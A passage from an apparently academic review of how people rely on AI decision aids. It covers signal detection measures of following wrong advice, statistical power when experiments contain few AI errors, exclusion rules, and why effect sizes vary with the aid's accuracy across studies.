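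In the hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from considering the human answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that this design was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

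The ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to estimate when every case is different. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the observed data as the true probabilities. If each case appears only once, this assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows the answer, which exaggerates the discrimination loss. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases, which gives a lower estimate of ideal performance.

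### When the aid's accuracy declines

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, used signal detection theory to study an AI whose advice got worse and then recovered. Across four experiments, a total of 131 people classified 216 images, either sorting geometric shapes into two types or telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. They did this first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice from a simulated AI. The advice had a 90% chance of being right for the first 72 images. This fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three blocks of 24 images, then returned to 90% for the last 72.

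The researchers calculated d′ for the images, so it measures how well participants distinguished the two types of image rather than right advice from wrong. They estimated each person's d′ with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values instead of a single figure. This suited the experiment because participants received far less wrong advice than right, which made estimates for trials with wrong advice less certain.

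Participants' average d′ was about 2.0 before the aid's accuracy declined, 1.3 to 1.4 during the decline and 2.0 afterwards. Most of this drop can be explained by the larger share of wrong advice. Over the whole session, participants followed 85.5% of right advice and 45.2% of wrong advice. If these rates had stayed constant, and participants had favoured neither type of image, d′ would still have fallen from about 1.9 to 1.2. Participants noticed the decline, since they reported less trust and more distrust after it. When the advice improved, their performance recovered but their trust did not.

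Half of the participants had read an instruction to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. They followed 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% in the other group, and performed no better.

The follow rates also give participants' sensitivity to wrong advice, which was about 1.2. The AI was right on 79.7% of images, and participants were right on 79.3% with its help. With the best single threshold for this sensitivity and accuracy, they would have followed 72% of the wrong advice and been right on 82% of images. An ideal decision-maker who knew the AI's accuracy in each block would have done even better, by following about 90% of wrong advice when the AI was most accurate and 22% when it was least accurate. Participants received no feedback on the AI's advice, so they could not have adjusted to its accuracy this precisely.

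### Oversight as error detection

These calculations assume that a person wants to make as many right decisions as possible, or to limit the total harm from mistakes. Someone who oversees an AI system may have a more specific job. EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, says effective oversight improves outcomes by preventing or mitigating harm, promoting fairness and improving decisions. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and propose using signal detection theory to study how well people do this.

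An overseer's sensitivity to errors is distinct from their response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the same evidence. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either. If unfair outputs count as errors along with inaccurate ones, researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can say whether an overseer missed one.

On this view, f_W matters even if following the aid maximises average accuracy. The ideal decision-maker with d′ = 1 and an aid of accuracy 0.95 overrides about six recommendations in 10,000. In a million decisions, the aid would make 50,000 errors and this person would accept about 49,600 of them, which makes them almost useless as a safeguard even though their judgement is sound. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, reach a related conclusion using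 a mathematical model that they apply to autonomous weapons. They find that people often contribute little to the outcome even when they have major functions, and they call broad policies of keeping a human in the loop misleading.

The law may also favour cautious overseers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) suggests that this focus could reflect a choice to accept some human error to keep humans in control of decisions. It also warns that overseers who discount AI outputs too much could lose the benefits of using AI. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) notes that people might consider a poor diagnosis a greater ethical breach if the clinician accepted the AI's output without reviewing it.

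The threshold formula can represent the argument from grave errors as a high cost ratio, but it can't represent the argument from the overseer's role, which concerns whether the safeguard works rather than whether the person decided well. However, telling overseers to be stricter leads them to override a lot of right advice if they struggle to recognise errors. To reduce f_W to 10%, a person with d′ = 1 would have to override 61% of right advice, while a person with d′ = 3 would have to override only 4%. Better evidence or more time for checking would help more. An organisation can also send disputed cases to a second person, which reduces the harm from wrongly overriding the aid.

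### What the calculations need

Researchers need enough error trials to estimate sensitivity. If a participant follows every wrong recommendation or none, z(f_W) is infinite and d′ is undefined. OECS describes a common correction that replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/N and a rate of 1 with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of trials of that kind. With two error trials, the corrected f_W can only be 25%, 50% or 75%. For a participant who follows 90% of right advice, d′ would then be 2.0, 1.3 or 0.6, respectively.

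Researchers also need to know how much each kind of mistake matters, and participants need some idea of the aid's accuracy. In a laboratory, researchers can set the stakes by paying for each right answer, but participants may care about other things, such as finishing quickly. In hospitals or courts, people may disagree about how much worse one mistake is than another. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a similar practical difficulty for regulators, who must choose between simple checklists that may not work and experiments that take a lot of resources.

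A measured change in threshold is not necessarily a mistake either. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. People who saw recommendations from an AI that was 70% accurate needed less evidence to answer "yes" than people without AI, but neither their sensitivity nor their accuracy differed significantly. People without AI were very reluctant to answer "yes", with a threshold 1.16 standard deviations above neutral, and recommendations lowered it by only 0.19 to 0.34. If themes were present about half the time and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, this shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, moved people closer to the best threshold.

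A single threshold can also be wrong for an aid that gives different kinds of advice. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the ideal user of a warning system has one threshold when the system gives a warning and another when it does not. The hypothetical passport aid from the previous section is 99% accurate, but when impostors are rare, 91% of its "mismatch" labels are wrong. An officer who assumed that every label was 99% likely to be right would trust the "mismatch" labels far too much.

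The assumption of normal distributions matters most when the aid is very accurate. Suppose half of an aid's errors are obvious and the other half look exactly like right advice. The best policy is to override the obvious errors and follow everything else, so the ideal rate of following wrong advice, f_W, is 50% whether the aid is right 60% or 99% of the time. Someone who followed 99% of this aid's wrong advice would be making a mistake, although it would not be one under the normal model.

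The formula also treats d′ as fixed, although d′ depends on how carefully people check. Someone who stops looking at the evidence because the aid is usually right will have a lower d′ as well as a higher f_W. Whether stopping is a mistake depends on how much time and effort checking takes, which the formula does not include.

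## How few error trials limit statistical power

With two error trials, a participant's follow rate on wrong advice, f_W, can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A researcher who wants to know whether a new display lowers f_W has to detect the change in scores as coarse as these. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For effects on f_W, power depends partly on the number of error trials per participant:

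k = N(1 − a)

A session of 40 trials contains 12 error trials when the aid is 70% accurate, six at 85%, two at 95% and one at 97.5%.

### How much an observed follow rate varies

Participants' observed follow rates differ partly because some people really do follow wrong advice more often than others, and partly by luck. Suppose people's true rates have a mean of p and a standard deviation of σ. Someone with a true rate of q follows wrong advice on any one error trial with probability q, so their observed share over k trials has a variance of q(1 − q)/k. Averaged over all participants, q(1 − q) equals p(1 − p) − σ², because the average of q² is p² + σ². Adding the real differences between people gives:

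variance of observed f_W = σ² + (p(1 − p) − σ²)/k

More error trials reduce only the second term.

Suppose a warning lowers f_W from 0.50 to 0.40, and σ is 0.2. To detect this with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher who compares two separate groups needs this many people in each:

n = 2 × variance × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.10²

The table uses the variance at the average rate of 0.45. Its last column gives the smallest difference researchers could detect with 80% power if they always tested 90 people per group.

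| Aid accuracy | Error trials in 40 | Standard deviation of observed f_W | People needed per group | Detectable difference with 90 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12 | 0.24 | 90 | 10 points |
| 0.85 | 6 | 0.27 | 118 | 11 points |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.38 | 226 | 16 points |
| 0.975 | 1 | 0.50 | 389 | 21 points |

If a researcher copies the sample size of 90 from an experiment with a 70%-accurate aid but uses a 97.5%-accurate one, the new experiment has only a 27% chance of detecting the ten-point drop. Each group would need 63 people even with unlimited error trials, because true rates differ from person to person.

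In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), each participant judged whether ten emails were fraudulent, with help from an AI that was wrong about two of them. The AI first detected features that people can understand, such as time pressure, and used them to make its prediction. On these two error trials, people who saw only the prediction were correct 55% of the time, compared with 68% for people who also saw the features. Because there were only two possible answers, f_W was 45% for the first group and 32% for the second.

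The 13-point difference was only just significant (p = 0.047). Each condition had about 90 people, so under the table's assumptions the researchers could reliably detect only differences of 16 points or more. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019) point out in *Power contours* that a study with low power that detects a real effect is likely to overestimate its size. The true difference may therefore be smaller than 13 points.

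Low power also makes nonsignificant results hard to interpret. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, for example, explanations made no significant difference to how often participants overrode wrong advice. With 120 people in each group and four error trials per person, the formula gives a detectable difference of about 11 points. The experiment therefore can't rule out that explanations changed f_W by several points in either direction.

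### Trading trials against participants

Baker and colleagues describe the same relationship for experiments in general. The variance of participants' average scores equals the variance between people, plus the within-person variance divided by the number of trials. They recommend plotting power on a chart with the number of participants on one axis and the number of trials on the other. A line on this chart, called a power contour, connects the combinations that give the same power.

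One of their examples uses data from 504 people who each made 100 choices between good and bad decks of cards. The standard deviation was 0.15 between people and 0.47 within a person, similar to the 0.20 and 0.46 in the example above. Increasing the number of trials from 5 to 40 reduced the number of people needed from about 400 to 200, but adding more trials did not reduce it further.

In research on overreliance, each extra error trial comes with many trials on which the aid is right. With a 95%-accurate aid, one more error trial means 20 more trials in total. Baker and colleagues' online tool can search for the cheapest design by treating the cost of recruiting a person as a number of extra trials, although they advise caution in using this feature. The table applies this idea to four points on the 80% power contour for the ten-point drop.

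| Trials per person | Error trials | People per group | Total cost if recruiting a person costs 20 trials | Total cost if it costs 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 389 | 15,560 | 46,680 |
| 40 | 2 | 226 | 13,560 | 31,640 |
| 120 | 6 | 118 | 16,520 | 25,960 |
| 240 | 12 | 90 | 23,400 | 30,600 |

When participants are cheap to recruit, as on an online platform, the best of these designs has only two error trials per participant. When recruitment is expensive, a session of 120 trials is better.

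These calculations assume that people behave the same way throughout a session. In the card experiment, people preferred the bad decks at first and later learned to prefer the good ones. When Baker and colleagues kept the trials in order, power fell to almost zero at around 60 trials, where the two preferences cancelled out. Something similar could happen if participants follow an aid's early errors and then reject later ones. A longer session would then give a more precise average of two different behaviours.

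### Measures that need a right first answer

Measures such as RSR use only error trials on which the participant's first answer was right. A person with an unaided accuracy of h has about N(1 − a)h of these. The number is smaller if people find the trials the aid gets wrong difficult, as in Shi and colleagues' data, where participants were right on only 37% of those trials.

The table shows both cases for a session of 40 trials. Participants with no usable trials have an undefined rate.

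| Error trials | Usable trials if people are right on 70% of them | Participants with none | Usable trials if people are right on 37% of them | Participants with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.4 | under 0.1% | 4.4 | 0.4% |
| 6 | 4.2 | 0.1% | 2.2 | 6% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 9% | 0.7 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 30% | 0.4 | 63% |

Dropping participants with an undefined rate mostly removes people who are bad at the task, who may also be the most inclined to follow the aid. Replacing the missing rates with zero, as Berger and colleagues did in some cases, makes people look less reliant than they are. Pooling all usable trials avoids undefined rates but gives more weight to people who were often right at first.

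### When everyone sees the same errors

The variance formula assumes that each participant's error trials are a fresh random sample from a large pool of errors. But in many experiments everyone sees the same few errors, so even 1,000 participants would reveal little about other errors.

Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, show that if all participants respond to the same cases, power typically approaches a maximum below 100% as the number of participants grows. That maximum depends on the sample of cases and may be low.

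Suppose a researcher compares f_W for two aids that make different errors. The true difference is ten points, and the rate at which people follow an error has a standard deviation of 15 points across cases. The table gives the highest power this comparison could reach with unlimited participants.

| Distinct errors per aid | Highest possible power |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13% |
| 6 | 21% |
| 12 | 37% |
| 36 | 81% |

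The calculation treats the variation between cases as known. If the researcher had to estimate it from three errors, power would be lower still.

Using the same errors in both conditions helps a lot, because both then include the same difficult cases. The choice of cases then adds noise to the comparison only if the condition affects some cases more than others. This works well for comparing two displays but is harder for two levels of accuracy, because the less accurate aid must be wrong on some cases that the other gets right. Researchers can limit the comparison to errors that both aids make, but a very accurate aid may leave only one or two.

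Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, showed every participant the same eight loan applications in the main session. The AI was wrong about three, two with high confidence and one with low confidence. Any result about wrong low-confidence advice therefore depends on one application. The finding that people follow high-confidence advice more often comes from comparing only four applications with four others. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but apparently not between applications, so this result is probably less certain than reported.

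Bogani and colleagues avoided part of this problem without taking more of participants' time. They chose six emails that the AI had misclassified and showed each participant two of them at random, one fraudulent and one legitimate. Six errors are still few, but they support general conclusions better than two errors shown to everyone.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, criticises the common advice to use dozens or even hundreds of cases. It argues that researchers should choose cases to ensure that an effect occurs for the hypothesised reason, rather than to make them resemble other cases. This is a good argument for some experiments on overreliance, such as one testing whether people reject wrong advice because an explanation exposes a flaw. In that experiment, a few carefully matched errors may be more informative than many random ones. But a statement such as "people follow 35%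 of wrong advice" is about errors in general, and a few hand-picked errors can't support it.

### Twelve errors in 160 face pairs

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested whether people rely less on an AI if they don't see its advice immediately. They used a real face-recognition model and tried to keep its true accuracy, so its advice was right on 92.5% of face pairs. They told participants that the AI could be wrong but not how often, and gave no feedback.

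In the first experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs. For half of the pairs, the AI's label appeared with the faces. For the other half, participants saw the label only if they asked, which they did 26.5% of the time. The AI was wrong on 12 pairs, so each participant had six error trials in each condition. Of the 12,800 responses, 960 were to pairs the AI got wrong.

Because each person took part in both conditions, stable differences between people cancel out. If σ is 0.2 and the condition changes everyone's f_W equally, 80 people with six error trials per condition are enough to detect a difference of about eight percentage points. Detecting the same difference between two separate groups, with six error trials per person, would take far more people.

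The result was close to that limit. The statistical model implies that a typical participant judging a typical pair gave the same answer as a wrong AI about 30% of the time when the label was always visible and 23% when they had to ask for it. The difference was not significant, and Kokje and colleagues suggest that they may have had too few wrong predictions to detect an effect. The reported standard errors are consistent with having to ask for the label doing anything from almost nothing to doubling the odds of a right answer.

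More participants would have narrowed this range, but they would hardly have improved the estimate of how much accuracy fell when the AI was wrong. The odds of a right answer were 0.11 times as high when the AI was wrong as when it was right, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.23, which corresponds to an f_W of roughly 17% to 48%. Responses varied more between face pairs than between participants (the variances in the model were 1.52 and 0.65). With only 12 pairs on which the AI was wrong, the variation between pairs alone produces an interval about this wide, so thousands more people judging the same pairs would have left it nearly unchanged.

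In the paper's second experiment, AI labels were always visible, but participants sometimes had to ask for a score of how similar the faces were. They asked on 19.9% of trials with wrong advice, or about 92 responses from 77 people. According to the abstract, showing scores on demand reduced overreliance, but the discussion states that the improvement on wrong advice was not significant.

The final experiment had three conditions and 120 pairs, so each of the 86 participants had only three error trials per condition. In one condition, participants answered first and saw the AI's label only if it contradicted their answer. They first answered correctly on 192 of the 258 error trials in this condition, then switched to the wrong answer on 31 of those 192 (16%). The measure of overreliance that excludes coincidental agreement is therefore based on 31 responses to at most nine different errors.

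Kokje and colleagues report overreliance as a share of all decisions. It was significantly lower when people answered before seeing the AI's label (0.9%) than when the label was visible from the start (2.12%). However, the first figure excludes wrong first answers that happened to match the AI's, while the second includes such matches. When both conditions are counted the same way, f_W is higher when people answered first (38%) than when they saw the label immediately (28%). People were also significantly less accurate on these pairs when they answered first, because nothing prompted them to reconsider a mistake that the AI shared.

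### Attention checks that catch strong followers

Researchers often exclude participants who don't seem to pay attention. If the exclusion rule depends on how people respond to advice, it can also change f_W.

In each block of 40 pairs, Kokje and colleagues included a check that showed a photograph of a man next to one of a woman, with an AI label that called them a match. They excluded anyone who failed two or more of these checks. A participant who accepted every label would fail, whether they were careless or had concluded that the AI was usually right and stopped looking at the faces. A study of overreliance should include the second kind of participant.

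The rule did little harm here, because it removed only two people, both from the second experiment. Even if they had followed all of the wrong advice, including them would have raised an f_W of 35% to less than 37%. The rule could matter more in other studies. If one participant in ten accepted all advice and the rest followed 30% of wrong advice, excluding the first group would lower f_W from 37% to 30% and hide much of the variation between people.

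These checks could also affect the participants who pass them. In the second experiment, where everyone saw every label, the checks added four blatant errors to the 12 real ones. This lowered the AI accuracy that participants experienced from 92.5% to about 90% and may have made them more suspicious.

An exclusion rule based on accuracy can bias results in either direction. Zhang and colleagues' rule, described earlier, removed people who had followed most of the wrong suggestions on difficult trials. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) used a rule that tended to remove the people who followed the AI least. In one of its tasks, people judged 12 factual claims before and after seeing an AI's response, which was always right, and the study excluded ten people who judged fewer than half of the claims correctly. People's first answers were right 63% of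 the time, so someone who ignored the AI completely had about an 11% chance of being excluded.

Cau and Spano used a safer check, in which the question itself states the required answer. The check doesn't involve the aid, so people can pass it no matter how much of the aid's advice they follow.

Even a neutral exclusion rule can remove much of a sample. Bogani and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or left the browser tab more than three times. This removed 38 of 401 people in the experiment with emails, but 209 of 551 (38%) in another where people identified sparrows. Some of those who left the tab may have been looking up the birds to check the AI's advice rather than ignoring the task.

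### Power analyses that include error trials

Before recruiting, Cau and Spano used the program G*Power to estimate how many people they needed. They entered a medium effect size, 80% power, a 1% significance level and the number of conditions, and their largest estimate was 286 people. The calculation didn't include how many loan applications the AI would get wrong, so the estimates would have been the same whether it made one error or four.

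The study had 288 participants in six conditions, or 48 per condition, with three error trials each. With σ = 0.2, a comparison of f_W between two conditions would have 80% power only for a difference of at least about 19 points, or 23 points at the study's stricter significance level. The planned tests were of overall reliance and accuracy, which use all eight applications. An exploratory analysis tested whether explanations affected people differently when the AI was right than when it was wrong, but the sample size calculation doesn't show that this analysis had enough power.

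Wu and colleagues estimated statistical power by simulation. They fitted a statistical model to a pilot study with 57 people to estimate how much responses varied between participants and between claims. They then set the effects they wanted to detect, generated artificial datasets with 100 to 500 people, and counted how often the analysis found the effects. Power exceeded 80% at 300 people.

This approach can account for repeated responses and differences between cases, which a standard formula usually ignores. Wu and colleagues' calculation still can't be used to plan a study of overreliance, because the factual task had no error trials and the other task asked for opinions. To adapt it, a researcher would simulate right and wrong advice separately, using the planned numbers of errors per person and distinct errors. The researcher should estimate power for the planned comparison of f_W,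 rather than for a comparison of accuracy or agreement over all trials. They should also repeat the simulation with different values of σ, since a small pilot with two errors per person gives only a rough estimate of it.

### What each remedy costs

Recruiting more people is often the easiest solution in online studies. At Wu and colleagues' base rate of $5.60 per person, two groups of 226 would cost about $2,500, compared with about $1,000 for two groups of 90. Specialists are much harder to find. Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment had 27 radiologists in three groups, and recruiting hundreds more would be unrealistic. Adding people also doesn't help researchers generalise to other errors if everyone sees the same ones.

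Longer sessions suit experiments where participants are scarce and decisions are quick. An aid that is 95% accurate makes 12 errors in 240 trials. Wu and colleagues' participants took a median of 32 minutes for 25 trials, so 240 trials at that pace would take about five hours. Tiredness, practice or experience with the aid may change how people respond to it long before then.

Showing different errors to different participants doesn't lengthen the session, but researchers have to find the errors first. To collect 36 errors, they would need to check an average of 720 cases for a 95%-accurate aid and 3,600 for a 99%-accurate one. Individual scores also become harder to compare, because some participants get easier errors than others.

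Enrichment keeps the session short, and lowering the aid's accuracy from 95% to 70% reduces the required group size from 226 to 90. It also makes the experiment less realistic, but researchers may have no choice with a 99.9%-accurate aid, because without enrichment it would make only one error per 1,000 trials on average.

Mixed-effects models don't require additional data. They estimate variation between both people and cases, and they can include participants with different numbers of error trials without calculating a separate rate for each person. Bogani and colleagues and Kokje and colleagues both used them. However, their models let only the average response vary between people and cases, which assumes that a display or type of advice has the same effect on every case. Researchers could let the effect vary too, but with only three distinct errors, they would have almost no information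 about how much it varies.

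## Why effect sizes differ between studies run at different accuracies

A warning can change people's behaviour in the same way in two large experiments, but the reported effects can still differ because the aids were wrong at different rates. This can happen when researchers measure final accuracy or divide an effect by the spread of participants' scores, or when people already follow nearly all wrong advice or hardly any.

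### A benefit that changes sign

In a task with two possible answers, people are right when they follow right advice or override wrong advice, so:

final accuracy = a·f_R + (1 − a)(1 − f_W)

Suppose a warning lowers the rate at which people follow correct advice (f_R) by 5 percentage points and the rate at which they follow wrong advice (f_W) by 15. With a 60%-accurate aid, people lose 0.60 × 5 = 3 points of accuracy and gain 0.40 × 15 = 6, so their accuracy rises by 3 points. With a 75%-accurate aid, the loss and the gain are both 3.75 points, so their accuracy doesn't change. With a 90%-accurate aid, they lose 4.5 points and gain 1.5, so their accuracy falls by 3. Whether a researcher would recommend the warning therefore depends on the accuracy of the aid used to test it.

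The accuracy at which the effect changes sign depends only on the two changes in behaviour:

break-even accuracy = change in f_W ÷ (change in f_R + change in f_W)

An intervention that lowers both follow rates helps below this accuracy, and one that raises both helps above it.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports two real interventions that raised both rates. Some participants saw the AI's separate assessments of each car's photographs and technical details, and some saw explanations. The table compares these interventions with the invented warning. For the real interventions, only the 0.75 accuracy column shows observed results. The other columns assume that people would have behaved the same way with an aid of different accuracy.

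| Intervention | Change in f_R | Change in f_W | Effect at a = 0.50 | at 0.60 | at 0.75 | at 0.90 | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented warning | −5.0 | −15.0 | +5.0 | +3.0 | 0 | −3.0 | 0.75 |
| Separate assessments | +4.9 | +6.1 | −0.6 | +0.5 | +2.2 | +3.8 | 0.55 |
| Explanations | +4.7 | +2.3 | +1.2 | +1.9 | +2.9 | +4.0 | 0.33 |

The 2.2-point gain from the separate assessments was not significant, and the researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only gains of at least 3.7 points. With a 90%-accurate AI, the same behaviour would have produced a gain of about that size. The AI's accuracy can therefore affect whether an intervention appears to work, even when it doesn't reverse the effect.

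The break-even accuracies are much less certain than they look in the table, because each participant saw only four errors. The 95% interval for the effect of the separate assessments on how often participants overrode wrong advice runs from almost no change to a fall of about 13 points. If the change in f_R is exactly 4.9 points, that interval allows a break-even accuracy anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.7.

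Schoeffer and colleagues warn that two interventions can look equally effective even though one leads people to override more advice and the other leads them to override less. For example, with a 60%-accurate aid, an intervention that raises f_R by 10 points and f_W by 7.5 improves accuracy by 3 points, the same as the invented warning. With a 90%-accurate aid, the intervention improves accuracy by about 8 points, while the warning reduces it by 3.

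### Standardised effects and the number of errors

Researchers often divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of participants' scores to compare results measured in different units. By convention, a standardised difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the score is f_W, the standardised difference depends on the number of error trials, because observed rates vary more when each person sees fewer errors.

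The table uses the example from the previous section, in which a warning lowers f_W from 0.50 to 0.40 and people's true rates have a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Error trials per person | Standard deviation of observed f_W | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| unlimited | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The warning has the same effect on behaviour in every row, but its standardised effect is twice as large with 12 error trials as with one. A meta-analysis, which combines results from many studies, would not correct for this. The margin of error of a standardised difference depends almost entirely on the number of participants, so two experiments of equal size would get nearly equal weight. Their effect sizes would average 0.31, and the gap between them could be mistaken for a real difference in how well the warning worked.

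The number of trials also affects standardised differences in scores that cover all trials. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants who saw both explanations and separate assessments were right 5.1 percentage points more often than those who saw neither, a standardised difference of 0.42. The standard deviation of participants' accuracy was 11.5 points, but the statistical model estimated almost no real differences between people. Nearly all of the spread was therefore due to chance, as each participant judged only 16 cars. If each had judged all 64 cars in the pool, the spread would have been about half as large, and the same 5.1 points would have given a standardised difference of about 0.84.

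Researchers can correct a standardised difference by dividing it by the square root of the scores' reliability, which is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between people. In the example above, reliability is 0.70 with 12 error trials and 0.16 with one, and the corrected difference is 0.50 in both cases. But with only one error trial per person, researchers can't estimate reliability from their data, because luck and real differences between people produce the same pattern of answers. The change in f_W in percentage points is simpler to report and doesn't depend on the number of error trials.

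### Little room for change

Percentage-point changes are also hard to compare when f_W is close to 0 or 1, because the same odds ratio produces a smaller change there. A warning that lowers f_W from 0.50 to 0.40 multiplies the odds of following wrong advice by two thirds. The table shows the effect of that odds ratio at other starting rates.

| f_W without the warning | f_W with the warning | Fall in percentage points |
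|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 5.7 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 10.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 9.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 4.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 2.3 |

When people follow 90% of wrong advice, the warning appears less than half as effective as when they follow 50%. Detecting the smaller change with one error trial per person would also take about 910 people per group instead of 389.

Measuring the relative increase in the share of errors that people catch reverses the order. At a starting rate of 0.50, the warning raises that share from 50% to 60%, an increase of one fifth. At 0.90, it raises the share from 10% to about 14%, an increase of more than two fifths. None of these scales is always the right one, and an odds ratio may not stay constant from one experiment to the next. If researchers publish both rates for each group, readers can calculate the effect on any scale.

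This problem is linked to accuracy because, in some of the experiments described earlier, people followed more wrong advice from the more accurate aid. If that is generally true, experiments with very accurate aids will start closer to the ceiling and tend to find smaller changes in percentage points.

Coincidental agreement also limits how far f_W can fall. In the tutoring experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues, tutors matched about half of the AI's wrong labels even without seeing them, so a warning that made them ignore the AI completely would lower f_W by only about 14 points. For the people recruited online, the same warning could lower it by 22 points. Adding cases that both people and the aid get wrong makes the possible drop even smaller.

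### How syntheses treat the aid's accuracy

Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of automation research used the aid's accuracy to predict whether it would help people. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a much larger synthesis, did not use accuracy this way. It covered 370 effects from 106 experiments in 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (a standardised difference of 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23).

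The results varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the second comparison. They tested whether features such as task type, AI type, and the presence of explanations could account for the rest, but they did not include the AI's accuracy. They had recorded the AI's performance in every experiment and plotted it against people's performance for 315 effects, but in the statistical analysis they considered only whether the people or the AI did better alone.

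Whether people or the AI performed better alone was one of the strongest predictors of how their combination compared with the better of the two. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (standardised difference −0.54), and better than people alone when people were better (0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

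Some of this pattern would appear even if people treated every AI the same way. The next table gives results for a hypothetical person who is right 70% of the time without the AI. They are calculated from the average switch rates in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets (34% when only the AI is right and 20% when only the person is right), assuming that the person's errors are independent of the AI's.

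| AI accuracy | Final accuracy | Compared with the person alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 68.1% | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.70 | 72.9% | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| 0.80 | 75.4% | +5.4 | −4.6 |
| 0.90 | 77.8% | +7.8 | −12.2 |

The person's responses to right and wrong advice stay the same as the AI improves, but the combination does better relative to the person and eventually much worse relative to the AI. Recording only which side did better also groups together AIs with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90, although the loss is almost three times as large at 0.90.

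The table does not explain why combinations did so well when people were better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both hotel reviews and bird images. People alone were right on 55% of the reviews and 81% of the images, which rose to 69% and 90% with the AI. The average switch rates would have given only about 63% and 81%. The large gain on bird images supports the idea that people who know a task well can recognise more of the AI's errors, although some participants had also read descriptions of how accurate the AI was on different types of case.

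Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations and suggest that researchers may wish to study them less. But an average effect near zero can also come from an intervention that helps with some aids and harms with others. For example, three equally large experiments on the invented warning, with aid accuracies of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, would give effects of +3, 0 and −3 points, which average to zero.

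There is some evidence that the average for explanations hides similar differences, though these are between experiments with and without feedback rather than between levels of accuracy. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants got feedback showing the right answers. In experiments with explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with a standardised difference of −0.31. With feedback, the estimate was +0.30, but it came from only 24 effects and its 95% interval included zero. None of the experiments varied feedback itself, so other differences between them may explain the result.

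The typical experiment in this collection had 30 trials and no feedback. A 90%-accurate aid makes three errors in 30 trials, while a 60%-accurate aid makes 12. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that some experiments measured accuracy on 15 images and others on as many as 500. They weighted effects by the variation between participants, which doesn't account for this difference.

*Augmentation or erosion?* is a narrative review that describes studies individually, so it doesn't average across accuracies. It calls the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias and states how many suggestions were wrong, so readers can at least take the 30% error rate into account when comparing the experiment with others.

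### Acceptance rates from ten datasets

Separate rates for right and wrong advice are a better basis for a synthesis, because they don't depend on how much of the advice is wrong. Berger and colleagues calculated such rates in their 2026 reanalysis of ten datasets, described earlier. The table shows how much the datasets differed. The two colonoscopy datasets, one from experts and one from less experienced doctors, share a row because both groups saw the same videos.

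| Task | AI accuracy | Cases | Approximate number of AI errors | Who gave the unaided answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 0.87 | 319 | 41 | other people |
| Book reviews | 0.84 | 50 | 8 | other people |
| Beer reviews | 0.84 | 50 | 8 | other people |
| Skin lesions (biopsy or not) | 0.83 | 24 | 4 | the same people |
| Skin lesions (melanoma or not) | 0.80 | 196 | 39 | the same people |
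| Colonoscopy videos | 0.79 | 504 | 106 | the same people |
| Fake videos | 0.78 | 54 | 12 | the same people |
| Rearrest | 0.67 | 1,983 | 654 | the same people |
| News headlines | 0.52 | 40 | 19 | other people |

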